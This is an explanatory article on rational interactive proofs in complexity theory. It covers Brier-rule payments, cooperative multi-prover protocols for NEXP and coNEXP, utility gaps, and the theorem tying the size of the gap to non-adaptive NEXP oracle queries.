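# Rational proofs with several provers, and what paying a team lets a verifier check

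## What is a rational proof, and why ask about more than one prover?

A rational proof is a way for a party with little computing power to get the right answer to a hard problem by paying for it. The weak party, called the verifier, questions one or more powerful parties, called provers, then pays them an amount that depends on their messages and on the verifier's own coin flips. The provers want to earn as much as possible on average, and the payment rule, which everyone knows in advance, ensures that they do so when the verifier ends up with the right answer. Azar and Micali introduced the idea in *Rational Proofs* (2012). It belongs to complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, and it grew out of an older kind of proof system in which nobody gets paid and the prover may lie.

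### Proofs by questioning

In that older system, the interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that some statement is true. The verifier can take only a number of steps that is polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, so a computation that needs 2ⁿ steps is out of reach. (For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ has 31 digits.) But the verifier may flip coins and ask follow-up questions. If the statement is true, an honest prover should get the verifier to accept with probability at least, say, 2/3. If it is false, no prover should be able to raise the probability of acceptance above 1/3. Repeating the exchange enough times makes the chance of error as small as desired.

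Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed that such a system can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who wins a two-player game under perfect play, provided the game ends after a polynomial number of moves. The class of problems that have interactive proofs is called IP, so the theorem is written IP = PSPACE.

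Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, give a version of the method that can be followed by hand and shows how questioning can replace so much computing. Suppose the prover claims that no setting of m yes-or-no variables makes a certain logical formula true. Checking this directly takes 2ᵐ trials. The verifier instead rewrites the formula as a polynomial that agrees with it whenever the variables are 0 or 1, and the claim becomes that a sum of 2ᵐ squares equals zero. The prover sends this sum with the first variable left open, which is a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the variable with a random number, and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable. A prover who began with a false total has to send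 a false polynomial to pass the check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the random number almost surely leaves him with another false value to defend. After m rounds no variables are left, and the verifier can compute the last value without help.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) had by then added a second prover, in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. They compare the provers to two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi but are interrogated in separate rooms and can't foresee the questions. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't talk to each other once the questioning starts. The paper proves that adding more provers beyond the second gains nothing, but its authors could not tell whether two provers could do more than one.

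Babai and colleagues showed that multi-prover interactive proofs (MIP) can decide exactly the problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. For example, suppose a short program describes a map with 2ⁿ countries by computing whether any two of them share a border. The problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match. If they are, a list of each country's colour proves it, but the list has 2ⁿ entries, too many for the verifier to read.

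One prover is a poor substitute for a fixed list of answers, because he can fit each answer to the questions he has already heard. If the verifier asks him the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, he will name two different colours whether or not a valid colouring exists. A second prover prevents this. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second, who doesn't know what else the first was asked. The second prover's answer can depend only on that question, so his answers amount to a fixed list, and the first prover risks being caught whenever he departs from it. If there are nᶜ questions, a departure goes unnoticed with probability at most 1 − 1/nᶜ, and nᶜ⁺¹ repetitions bring the chance that he is never caught below e⁻ⁿ.

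A fixed list is still not enough, since a bad colouring might have only one bad border among exponentially many, and a few random checks would miss it. The verifier therefore uses the polynomial trick again, requiring the provers to answer from a low-degree polynomial that encodes the whole list. Two different polynomials of low degree have different values at most points, so a fault in one place shows up nearly everywhere. Much of the work of Babai and colleagues goes into testing that the answers come from something close to such a polynomial.

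### What is known about the classes

P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, lies inside NP, the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that are quick to check. NP lies inside PSPACE, PSPACE inside EXP (exponential time), and EXP inside NEXP. Complexity theorists have proved few of these classes different, but they have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP. It follows that two provers can convince a verifier of answers that no polynomial-time computer could find without coin flips. The claim excludes computers that flip coins because nobody has ruled out that coin flips would help a great deal. Nobody can yet make the same claim for one prover, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE.

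NEXP has a counterpart, coNEXP, which contains the problems whose no-answers have long proofs. One such claim is "Three colours are not enough for this map". The only evident way to prove it is to go through all the colourings, and there are far more than exponentially many. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) lists three separations that are widely believed but unproved: PSPACE ≠ EXP, EXP ≠ NEXP and NEXP ≠ coNEXP. Even the claim that two provers are more powerful than one therefore rests on a belief, though a very firmly held one, since a second prover would add no power if PSPACE equalled NEXP.

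Paid provers will lead to complexity classes slightly above NEXP. Theorists describe these classes with an oracle, an imagined device that answers any question of one kind in a single step. A polynomial-time computer with a NEXP oracle could use it to check whether map A has a valid colouring, check the same for map B, and report whether exactly one of them does. Its queries are adaptive if it can get each answer before choosing the next question, and non-adaptive if it must list all its questions before getting any answers. Adaptive queries can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. For example, finding a whole number between 1 and 1,000 by asking "is it greater than k?" takes at most ten adaptive questions, since each one halves the range, but 999 non-adaptive ones.

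Two vertical bars mark non-adaptive access. P^||NEXP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time computer can solve with non-adaptive queries to a NEXP oracle. P^||NEXP[O(1)] allows only a constant number of queries, regardless of input size. EXP^||NP gives an exponential-time computer non-adaptive access to an NP oracle, with queries that may be exponentially long. All of these classes contain both NEXP and coNEXP. For the first two, this is because the computer can make one query to the oracle and, for coNEXP, reverse the answer.

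### Merlin wants to be paid

The literature often calls the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. In Azar and Micali's story, Merlin has grown tired of enlightening his king for free and demands money for each theorem. He still has unlimited powers, but he is now greedy rather than malicious, so he lies only when lying earns him more. Arthur has a fixed budget and can pay any amount up to it. The arrangement is a rational proof for a function f if, on every input x, Merlin's expected payment is highest only when Arthur learns f(x).

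Their first example is a counting problem. A formula has n yes-or-no variables, and Arthur wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ settings make it true. Merlin sends a single number, y. Arthur computes p = y/2ⁿ, the fraction of true settings that Merlin has in effect claimed, tries one setting at random, and pays

- 1 + 2p − (p² + (1 − p)²) if that setting makes the formula true;
- 1 + 2(1 − p) − (p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not.

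This is a shifted form of Brier's rule, published in 1950 as a way of scoring weather forecasts. It is an example of a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula under which an expert earns the most by reporting the probabilities he really believes. If q is the true fraction, a little algebra puts the expected payment at

2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

Merlin controls only p, so his best choice is p = q. For example, if a formula has three variables and six of the eight settings make it true, the honest answer of six earns him 1.625 on average, while an answer of four or eight would earn 1.5.

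Arthur reads one number and evaluates the formula once, without checking the count, so his work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. In the classical protocol, he had to question the prover for as many rounds as there were variables. But the saving depends heavily on Merlin's greed. With 100 variables, a count that is off by one costs Merlin 2/4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰ of a unit of money. Chen and colleagues object that a prover with so little to lose might well get lazy and send a default answer without computing anything.

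If Merlin cares about such sums, paying him lets a verifier check much more in a short conversation. Azar and Micali show that the problems with constant-round rational proofs are exactly those in the counting hierarchy. At the bottom level of this hierarchy, the problem is to decide whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. At each higher level, it is to decide whether more than half of the cases pass a test, where the test is itself a problem from the level below. Classical proofs with a constant number of rounds cannot cover even the bottom level, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

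The advantage disappears when the conversation can run for polynomially many rounds. One rational prover can then settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, just as an unpaid one can, although the protocols are simpler. He can settle all of PSPACE because the class is closed under complement, so the right answer has a classical interactive proof whether it is yes or no. Merlin announces that answer, gives the proof, and collects his fee if Arthur accepts. He can settle nothing outside PSPACE because a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible continuation of the conversation, one at a time, find the messages that earn Merlin the most, and so work out his answer.

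### Several Merlins

Azar and Micali left open whether several rational provers can do more than one can. Without payments, adding a second prover extends what the verifier can check from PSPACE to NEXP, so one might expect a similar gain with payments. But payments create a new problem, which Azar and Micali encountered with a single prover. When Arthur asks Merlin several questions in a row, Merlin may lie on the first, at a small cost, to earn more on the later ones.

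Under the counting payment, an honest Merlin earns 2 − 2q(1 − q) on average, which is 2 when all the settings give the same result and 1.5 when they split evenly. If his first answer affects what the second question is about, he would be tempted to give up 0.125 on the first question to turn the second from one where the settings split evenly into one where they all agree, which pays 0.5 more.

Azar and Micali got around this by first imagining independent Merlins, each of whom answers one question and cares about his own reward. They then showed that, for problems in the counting hierarchy, a single Merlin can replace them all if the later payments shrink fast enough. Let Δ be the least that any lie costs him on a question at full pay. Arthur multiplies the payment for each further question by another factor of Δ/(1 + Δ), so all the later payments together come to less than Δ. If a lie costs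 at least one cent and the first question pays up to a dollar, the later questions together pay less than a cent, so Merlin can't gain by lying on the first question to earn more on the rest.

This repair turns several provers back into one, so it could not show whether several can do more than one. In the conference version of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for provers who cooperate, where one may lie to give later provers a chance at a larger payment. They still show that several provers can do more than one, assuming PSPACE and NEXP differ.

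How serious the difficulty is depends on what each prover wants. In a cooperative multi-prover rational proof (MRIP), the provers share one payment. They plan together but answer separately, and they try to maximize the total, so it can make sense for one to take a loss that benefits another. Chen and colleagues see something like this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where people who post jobs often check one worker's answers against another's. The workers have probably never met, but they are a team in the sense that their answers need to match. In a non-cooperative rational proof (ncRIP), the verifier pays each prover separately, and each tries to maximize its own pay. A prover therefore has no reason to take a loss for another, though its pay may still depend on the other's answers. In a refereed game, two provers argue opposite sides of the question,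 and whatever one wins the other loses.

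## How does a verifier pay a team so that a wrong answer costs it money?

In a cooperative multi-prover rational proof (MRIP), the verifier makes one payment to the whole team, so the payment rule must ensure that the team earns less by lying. Chen and colleagues define these proofs and a measure of how much a lie costs the team. They then give two protocols for NEXP. One makes lying expensive, while the other requires very little work from the verifier but lets the team tell some lies at almost no cost.

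### The rules

The verifier and the provers start with the same input x and a yes-or-no question about it. The provers first agree on a plan. Each then talks to the verifier over a private channel and has no contact with the others, because provers who could see all the messages would amount to a single prover. The verifier keeps its coin flips secret, and each prover remembers all the messages it has exchanged with the verifier.

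The provers speak first, and the first prover's first bit is the answer bit, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The verifier then sends each prover a message, the provers reply, and so on for at most polynomially many rounds. At the end, the verifier computes a total payment R, between −1 and 1, from the input, its own coin flips and all the messages. Everyone knows the payment rule in advance. A negative payment is a fine. Fines are used only to make the protocols easier to follow, since adding 1 to every payment would remove them without changing the difference in payment between any two plans. The provers may split the money however they like, as long as they agree on the shares in advance.

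A plan s specifies what each prover sends next, given the messages he has seen so far. Once the provers choose a plan, only the verifier's coin flips are uncertain, so every plan has an expected payment u(s). The protocol is an MRIP protocol for a problem if, on every input, every plan with the highest expected payment gives the right answer bit. Requiring only one of the best plans to be truthful would not be enough, because if the verifier always paid 1, lying plans would have the same expected payment as truthful ones.

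The verifier adopts the answer bit as its output even if later messages give it reason to doubt the answer. Provers who want as much money as possible never choose a plan that creates such doubt, and Chen and colleagues say that the requirement does not change which problems the system can settle. It also makes lying simple to define, since a plan misleads the verifier if its first bit is wrong.

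### How much a lie should cost

The definition of an MRIP protocol so far allows a wrong answer to cost the team as little as a billionth of a cent. Perfectly greedy provers would still tell the truth, but real provers also have to pay for their computation. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) considers a Merlin who spends $1 on every step. If a problem takes n³ steps, solving it costs him $n³, while giving a default answer such as 0 costs him nothing. Unless the right answer pays at least $n³ more than the default, he does better by giving the default.

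The utility gap measures what a lie costs. A protocol has a utility gap of α(n) if, for every input of length n, every best plan s and every plan s′ with the wrong answer bit,

u(s) − u(s′) > 1/α(n).

The plan s′ can be any lying plan, so even the best one must lose the team more than 1/α(n). A smaller α therefore guarantees a larger loss. If α is 7, liars lose more than 1/7 however long the input is. If α is n², the loss on a 100-bit input may be little more than 1/10,000, and if α is 2ⁿ, it may be about 10⁻³⁰. Every MRIP protocol has at least an exponential gap, because a polynomial-time verifier can't compute payments fine enough to make the loss any smaller.

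All of this assumes a fixed budget. If the verifier could multiply all its payments by n², a gap of n² would become a constant gap without any other change to the protocol. Azar lets the budget grow with the input. In Azar's simplest protocol, Merlin reports how many of n input bits are 1, and Arthur looks at one random bit and pays by Brier's rule. To make any miscount cost Merlin at least $1,000, Arthur multiplies the payments by 1,000n². For n = 100, he must be ready to pay up to $20 million, and an honest Merlin can expect at least $15 million. Chen and colleagues instead keep every payment between −1 and 1, so they can increase the penalty only by improving the protocol.

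Their gap also differs from earlier ones in what it penalizes. Azar and Micali wanted every departure from the honest strategy to be expensive, even one that leaves the verifier with the right answer. As Azar states it, any such departure has to cost Merlin more than $1,000. This requirement is too strong if Merlin can flip coins too. He could depart from the honest strategy in one conversation out of a trillion, or even fewer, and his expected loss would be at most that fraction of the budget. Chen and colleagues say that Guo, Hubacek, Rosen and Vald had already pointed out that even Azar and Micali's own protocol doesn't meet the requirement.

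Guo and co-authors set a weaker requirement. A prover must lose a noticeable amount of money if he leaves the verifier with a wrong answer noticeably often, meaning with a probability of at least one over some polynomial in n. Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, restate this idea in terms of Δ, the smallest possible loss for a prover who is always wrong. A prover who is wrong with probability ε then loses at least εΔ. For example, if Δ is 1/6, a prover who is wrong one time in ten loses at least 1/60.

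Chen and colleagues use a gap that falls between these two. The provers may lose little by sending false messages if the answer bit is right, but they must lose the full amount if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues note that any protocol that meets their condition also meets Guo and co-authors' condition, but not the reverse.

### A sure payment or a gamble

Suppose the verifier wants to know whether three colours are enough for a map with 2ⁿ countries. This is a typical NEXP problem, so if the answer is yes, two provers can establish it with a classical multi-prover proof. Chen and colleagues wrap a payment rule around that proof:

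1. The first prover sends the answer bit.
2. If the answer is no, the verifier pays 1/2 and the conversation ends.
3. If the answer is yes, the verifier puts the team through the classical proof. It pays 1 if the team passes and 0 if the team fails.

If honest provers with a true claim always pass, and provers with a false claim pass with probability at most 1/3, the expected payments are as follows.

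| Right answer | Team says yes | Team says no | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No | at most 1/3 | 1/2 | at least 1/6 |

Whatever the right answer is, the team earns at least 1/6 more by giving it than by lying. This bound holds for maps of any size, so the protocol has a constant utility gap.

Any payment for "no" between 1/3 and 1 would make honesty the best policy, and 2/3 would make either lie cost at least 1/3. The advantage of 1/2 is that it also works with a classical proof in which honest provers sometimes fail. If they pass with probability only 2/3, an honest "yes" still earns at least 2/3 on average, so a false "no" costs at least 1/6. If honest provers always pass, the verifier can also repeat the classical proof and pay for "yes" only if the team passes every time. Five repetitions reduce a false claim's chance of passing to at most 1/243, so a false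 "yes" costs almost 1/2, and the budget stays the same.

Two provers and three rounds are enough, because the classical proof has a version in which the verifier asks each of two provers one question and gets one reply from each. The first round carries the answer bit, the second the questions and the third the replies. A protocol needs at least three rounds to benefit from a second prover. With only one round, the provers would agree on all their messages beforehand, so one prover could send them all. Adding a second round wouldn't help, because it would carry only the verifier's questions and leave no round for the replies.

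The protocol has a weakness if provers have to pay for their own computing, as in Azar's example. Suppose the verifier pays in units of $100, so "no" earns $50 and a successful "yes" earns $100. Before doing any work, the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the map has a valid colouring. It can say "no" at once and collect $50, or work out the answer first and expect to collect $50.50. If the work costs more than 50 cents, the team is better off guessing "no", even though a wrong guess would lose it $50. The utility gap doesn't rule this out, because it compares payments on one input at a time, as if the provers already knew the answer. In the model they do, since computing costs them nothing. A verifier that hires real provers would have to set the payments based on how likely each answer is and how much it costs to find.

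### How a team can prove a negative

The payment of 1/2 for "no" lets a paid team convince the verifier that a map has no valid colouring. Two provers in a classical proof probably can't do this in general, since that would imply that NEXP equals coNEXP.

In the paid protocol, the verifier accepts a "no" without proof because the team earns only 1/2 for it. If a valid colouring existed, the team could have found it, passed the classical proof and earned 1. Since it settled for 1/2, there must be no such colouring.

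This reasoning assumes that the team wants money. Provers willing to give up half a unit to mislead the verifier can convince it of a false "no" every time, and the protocol would not detect them. A classical verifier has to be safe against such provers, so it can't accept a "no" in the same way.

Chen and colleagues generalize this observation by proving that MRIP is closed under complement. This means that if a team can settle a question, it can also settle the same question with yes and no swapped. For instance, suppose the new question is whether the map has *no* valid colouring. The verifier flips the answer bit when it arrives, runs the rest of the old protocol as if the first prover had sent the flipped bit, and makes the same payment, but it outputs the bit the first prover actually sent. Each plan for the old protocol corresponds to exactly one plan for the new one, in which the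 first prover sends the opposite first bit and everyone otherwise behaves as before. The two plans earn the same, so the best plans in the two protocols also correspond, and the verifier gets the right answer. The number of provers, the number of rounds and the utility gap stay the same.

Two provers, three rounds and a constant gap are therefore enough for every problem in NEXP and every problem in coNEXP. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believe, paid teams can settle more problems than unpaid ones, even when every lie must cost them a fixed share of the budget.

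The same flip doesn't work for classical proofs. If a verifier accepted "there is no colouring" whenever the provers failed to prove that there is one, the provers could fool it by failing on purpose, whereas paid provers would lose money by doing so.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) makes the comparison with classical proofs more exact by showing how to replace any payment between 0 and 1 with a decision to accept or reject, so that the probability of acceptance equals the expected payment. A payment of 0.4, for instance, becomes a 40% chance of acceptance. In a classical proof system, the chance of acceptance must be high on every input where the claim is true and low on every input where it is false, whereas the utility gap only compares two answers to the same question about the same input.

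If the payments also meet the common standard, the verifier can turn the rational proof into a classical one. They do for the question "does the map have a valid colouring?", since honest teams earn 1 if it has one and 1/2 if it hasn't. They don't for the opposite question, because an honest team earns 1/2 when the claim is true and 1 for admitting that it is false.

### Paying for a table too long to read

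The simple protocol contains a complete classical proof, with all its polynomials and tests, so the verifier saves little work by paying. Chen and colleagues therefore give another protocol that replaces the classical proof with a scoring rule. They state it for Oracle-3SAT, a problem Babai and colleagues had used in their work on NEXP. A computer can translate any problem in NEXP into Oracle-3SAT in polynomial time.

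Oracle-3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any table of yes-or-no entries passes a long list of checks. The table has 2ˢ entries, one for each string of s bits. There are 2ᵐ checks, each a string of m = r + 3s bits, and three stretches of s bits within each check identify three entries of the table. A logical formula B takes the check and those three entries and comes out true if the table passes the check and false if it doesn't. Like the list of colours for the map, the table is a proof too long for the verifier to read.

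Azar and Micali's payment for counting doesn't work here with a single prover. The prover would say how many checks his best table passes, and Arthur would try a random check and pay him according to the result. In the counting problem, Arthur could try out a setting of the variables by himself. Here he needs three table entries for each check, and only the provers have the table. A single prover could invent entries to suit each check, so the results wouldn't be a fair sample of how any one table performs.

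The second prover is there to stop this. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The first prover sends the answer bit and a number a, which should be the number of checks that the team's table passes. If the two contradict each other ("yes" with a below 2ᵐ, or "no" with a equal to 2ᵐ), the verifier fines the team 1 and stops.
2. The verifier picks two checks at random, a qualifying check and a scored check. Together they involve six table entries. It asks the first prover for all six, then picks one of them at random and asks the second prover for it.
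3. If the two provers disagree about that entry, the verifier fines the team 1.
4. If they agree but the table fails the qualifying check, the verifier pays 0.
5. If the table passes, the verifier treats p = a/2ᵐ as a forecast of the result of the scored check and pays by Brier's rule, divided by 11.

As in the classical proof, the second prover hears only one question, so his answers amount to a fixed table that lists one answer for each possible question, and the team is committed to that table.

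The first prover sees all six names and might want to adjust some entries to help the table pass. If he changes even one of the six, the verifier catches him with probability at least 1/6. Brier's rule never pays more than 2/11 here, so the most the team can expect if he cheats is

−1/6 + (5/6)(2/11) = −1/66.

If the verifier sticks to the table, the team never gets less than 0. He divides by 11 because, by this calculation, it is the smallest whole number that makes cheating always lose money on average. If he divided by 10, a cheating team might break even.

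### Brier's rule, and being honest about a bad table

In general form, Brier's rule is a score for someone who gives a probability D(ω) to each possible outcome ω. When a particular outcome occurs, the forecaster's score is

2D(ω) − Σ D(·)² − 1,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The score lies between −2 and 0, so the protocols add 2 to avoid negative payments. As in the counting problem, the forecaster does best on average by being honest. For example, suppose the chance of sun is 70% and that of rain 30%. A forecaster who says so earns 1.82 if the sun shines and 1.02 if it rains, an average of 1.58. If he exaggerates and says 90%, he earns 1.98 or 0.38, an average of 1.5. With a great many outcomes, the sum of squares would be hard to compute, but a check has only two: the table passes or it fails.

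A weather forecaster can't affect the weather, but the provers choose their own table, and so choose the probability they must forecast. If a table passes a fraction d of the checks, and the team reports d truthfully, the average payment under Brier's rule is 2(d² − d + 1)/11. This is lowest when d is 1/2 and highest when d is 0 or 1, because a table that fails every check is as predictable as one that passes them all. Under Brier's rule alone, a team could therefore earn the maximum by choosing a table that fails every check and reporting that d is 0.

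Chen and colleagues make use of the same property, which caused a problem with a single Merlin because it gave him an incentive to lie on one question to make the answer to the next more predictable. As far as they know, nobody had discussed how the expected Brier score varies from one distribution to another, since in all earlier uses the expert could not change the distribution.

First they have to get rid of the reward for tables that fail everything, and this is the purpose of the qualifying check. A table that passes a fraction d of the checks passes this one with probability d, and otherwise earns nothing. The verifier picks the two checks independently, so the average payment for a truthful report is

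d × 2(d² − d + 1)/11 = 2d(d² − d + 1)/11.

This rises steadily from d = 0 to d = 1, because its slope, (2/11)(3d² − 2d + 1) = (2/11)(2d² + (1 − d)²), is always positive. The team therefore does best by choosing the table that passes the most checks. If some table passes them all, the team earns 2/11 by choosing it, reporting a = 2ᵐ and answering yes. If none does, the best table has d below 1, the truthful report is below 2ᵐ, and the team has to answer no to avoid the fine in the first step.

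The proof does not cover one case. If the formula is so restrictive that no table passes any check, the team always fails the qualifying check and earns 0 whether it answers yes or no, so it has no reason to answer truthfully. The verifier can fix this by flipping a coin for each check and letting the table pass automatically on heads. The fraction of passes becomes (1 + d)/2, which is at least 1/2 and still equals 1 only for a perfect table.

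### The price of cheap checking

The verifier now does very little work. It flips a number of coins proportional to the length of the formula, exchanges a similar number of bits with the provers, evaluates the formula twice, and calculates the payment with a fixed number of arithmetic operations. However, lying may reduce the provers' payment by only a tiny amount.

Suppose no table passes every check, and the team's best one passes a fraction d. If the team wants to claim that the table is perfect, it has to report p = 1. Brier's rule then pays 2/11 if the table passes the scored check and 0 if it fails. Since the table must also pass the qualifying check, the team earns 2d²/11 on average. Compared with telling the truth, it loses

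2d(d² − d + 1)/11 − 2d²/11 = 2d(1 − d)²/11.

| Fraction of checks passed, d | Pay for telling the truth | Pay for claiming d = 1 | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| 3/4 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.181 | 0.181 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, the team's table fails only one check in 1,024, and lying about it costs the team less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ units. A false "no" can cost even less. If a perfect table exists, the team can use it, claim that it fails exactly one of the 2ᵐ checks, and answer no. This costs 2/(11 × 4ᵐ), which is about 10⁻⁶¹ for m = 100. The protocol therefore has only an exponential gap.

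Repeating the protocol doesn't increase the team's loss from lying relative to the verifier's budget. If the verifier pays the average over a thousand runs, the budget and the loss from lying in every run both stay the same, and if it pays the sum, both grow a thousandfold. Repetition helps in the simple protocol because the verifier repeats the classical proof but pays only once, and each extra test makes a false claim less likely to survive.

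An exponential gap is probably not very useful. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) describes a verifier that wants to check one message but asks a prover a completely random question, which has only an exponentially small chance of being the relevant one. Perfectly rational provers still answer honestly, since even that chance changes their expected payment a little, but the paper concludes that such guarantees don't lead to meaningful protocols.

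For NEXP, the verifier can impose a large penalty for a wrong answer if it does the work of a classical proof, or it can do very little work if its provers care about amounts as small as 10⁻⁶¹. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can have both a constant or polynomial gap and a workload that grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

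## How does the size of the penalty limit what a team can prove?

When a problem comes down to a single NEXP question, a lie can cost the team a fixed share of the budget, however long the input is. Many problems involve several such questions. The verifier then has to spread the same budget over all of them, so each lie costs less. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this trade-off is exact. A team can settle a problem with a utility gap of α if and only if a polynomial-time computer could settle it with α non-adaptive queries to a NEXP oracle. In symbols,

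α(n)-MRIP = P^||NEXP[α(n)],

where α(n)-MRIP is the class of problems that have MRIP protocols with a gap of at most a constant times α(n). The theorem holds for any α that takes positive whole values, grows no faster than a polynomial, and is computable in polynomial time. For example, α could be log n or √n, suitably rounded. If the gap has to be constant, teams can settle exactly the problems in P^||NEXP[O(1)]. If it can be any polynomial, they can settle exactly those in P^||NEXP.

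### Spreading one budget over several questions

Suppose the verifier has short descriptions of four huge maps and wants to know whether exactly two of them have a valid colouring with three colours. A computer with a NEXP oracle would ask about each map and count the yeses. The verifier can run the same program, with the provers in place of the oracle:

1. The first prover sends the answer bit for the whole problem.
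2. The verifier runs the program until it has produced its complete list of queries.
3. For each query, the verifier runs the constant-gap protocol for NEXP, which pays 1/2 for "no", 1 for a "yes" that survives a classical proof, and 0 for a "yes" that doesn't. It records the team's answer and the payment.
4. The verifier runs the rest of the program using the team's answers. If the output differs from the answer bit, it fines the team 1. Otherwise, it pays the average of the recorded payments.

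The fine forces a team that wants to mislead the verifier to give at least one false answer about a map. Without it, the team could answer every query truthfully, collect the full average, and still send the wrong answer bit.

Say that maps A and B have valid colourings and C and D don't, so the right answer is yes. Here is what the team earns if it tells the truth, and what it earns from three ways of getting the verifier to output "no":

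| What the team says about the maps | Average payment | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about all four, with answer bit "yes" | 0.75 | none |
| The truth about all four, with answer bit "no" | −1 | 1.75 |
| A has no colouring | 0.625 | 1/8 |
| C has a colouring | at most 0.708 | at least 1/24 |

The cheapest lie is a false "yes". It costs the team at least 1/6 on a single map, and averaging over four maps reduces this to 1/24. If the team lied about both A and C, the two errors would cancel and the verifier would still get the right answer, but the team would lose at least 1/6.

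The same calculation works for any list of α queries. An honest team always earns at least 1/2, so a fine costs it at least 3/2. A false answer to a query costs at least 1/(6α), and it can't raise the payment for any other query, because the list doesn't depend on the answers. The utility gap is therefore at most a constant times α.

The verifier could save most of its work by having the team commit to all its answers, then picking one query at random and paying only for that answer. The expected payment would equal the average payment over all the queries, so each lie would reduce the team's expected payment by the same amount as before.

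Two provers and three rounds are enough, however many queries there are. The provers can run the program themselves to find the queries, so the first prover sends the answer bit and all the answers to the queries at once. The verifier then starts a classical proof for every "yes", sends each prover all its questions in one bundle, and gets a bundle of replies. Seeing the questions about all the maps together doesn't help a prover, because the verifier flips fresh coins for each proof. The prover can't learn from the questions about map A what the verifier is asking the other prover about map C. Since the payment is just a sum, the team can only raise it by doing better on some individual map.

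### Finding the answer without the provers

Chen and colleagues show that a cleverer protocol cannot settle harder problems while keeping the same penalty. For any MRIP protocol with gap α, they show how a polynomial-time computer with a NEXP oracle can work out which answer the best-paid team would give, without consulting any provers.

The computer divides the range of possible payments, from −1 to 1, into 4α intervals of length 1/(2α). It then asks the oracle two questions about each interval:

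- Does any plan for the provers have an expected payment in this interval?
- Does any plan with answer bit 1 have an expected payment in this interval?

It finds the highest interval that contains a plan, and says yes if that interval contains a plan with answer bit 1.

For α = 4, there are 16 intervals of length 1/8, so the computer makes 32 queries. Suppose the best plan earns 0.6. The oracle reports that the three intervals above 0.625 are empty and that the one from 0.5 to 0.625 is not. Since the protocol has a gap of 4, every plan with the wrong answer bit earns more than 1/4 less than the best plan, and so less than 0.35, which is outside the best plan's interval. That interval may contain many plans, some with false messages later in the conversation, but they all begin with the right answer bit. The computer therefore needs to know only roughly how much the best plan earns and which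 answer bit goes with that amount, without finding the plan itself.

A NEXP oracle can answer these questions because a plan is an exponentially long proof. Each prover's part of the plan is a table listing his reply to every series of messages he might have seen. If those messages come to at most 100 bits in total, the table has about 2¹⁰¹ rows. To check that a plan belongs in an interval, a computer with exponential time can go through every sequence of the verifier's coin flips, look up the provers' replies, and average the payments. The queries are short because each contains only the input, the number of the interval, and which of the two questions to answer.

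The oracle has to be this powerful because plans are so long. In a later paper, Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to a single prover who sends one message to a verifier with very little memory. The prover's plan has only polynomial length, so an NP oracle is enough, and the number of queries again matches the gap.

A large penalty makes the team's answer easy to predict. If a lie costs the team more than 1/4, the computer can measure the highest payment coarsely, with 32 queries. If a lie may cost as little as 1/100, the computer has to use intervals 25 times shorter, which takes 800 queries. When the gap is constant, a constant number of queries is enough to find the team's answer, so the protocol can only settle problems that those queries could settle without it.

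The theorem also suggests why nobody has a general way to increase the penalty on a fixed budget. A verifier can strengthen a classical proof by repeating it. Suppose a similar method could turn any polynomial gap into a constant one. A team can settle whether an even number of n maps have valid colourings by answering a question about each map, with a gap proportional to n. If the method made that gap constant, a computer could settle the question with a fixed number of NEXP queries, however large n is. That seems unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. If PSPACE equalled NEXP, for example, P^||NEXP[O(1)] and P^||NEXP would be the same class, and a constant gap would be enough for both.

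### Why the verifier has to fix its questions first

The protocol for several queries works only if the verifier lists them all before it hears any answers. Suppose it instead runs a program whose later questions depend on earlier answers. The program first asks whether map A has a valid colouring. If the answer is no, it asks about B and C, and if the answer is yes, it asks about D and E. It outputs "yes" if the last two maps both have valid colourings. A, B and C have none, while D and E do, so the right output is "no".

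An honest team says "no" three times and earns 1/2 each time, for a total of 1.5 before averaging. A dishonest team says that A has a colouring. It will probably fail the classical proof and earn nothing for that answer, but the verifier then asks about D and E. The team can truthfully say "yes" to both, pass both proofs, and earn at least 2 in total. It pays no fine, because the program's output matches the "yes" it sent as its answer bit at the start. The verifier therefore pays more for the wrong answer than it would have paid for the right one.

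The verifier could prevent this by paying nothing if any proof fails, assuming honest provers always pass. But the team can use a false "no" in the same way, and a "no" requires no proof. Suppose map A did have a colouring, and answering honestly led to questions about two maps without one. The team would earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. If it instead denied that A has a colouring, and so was asked about two maps that do have one, it would earn 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

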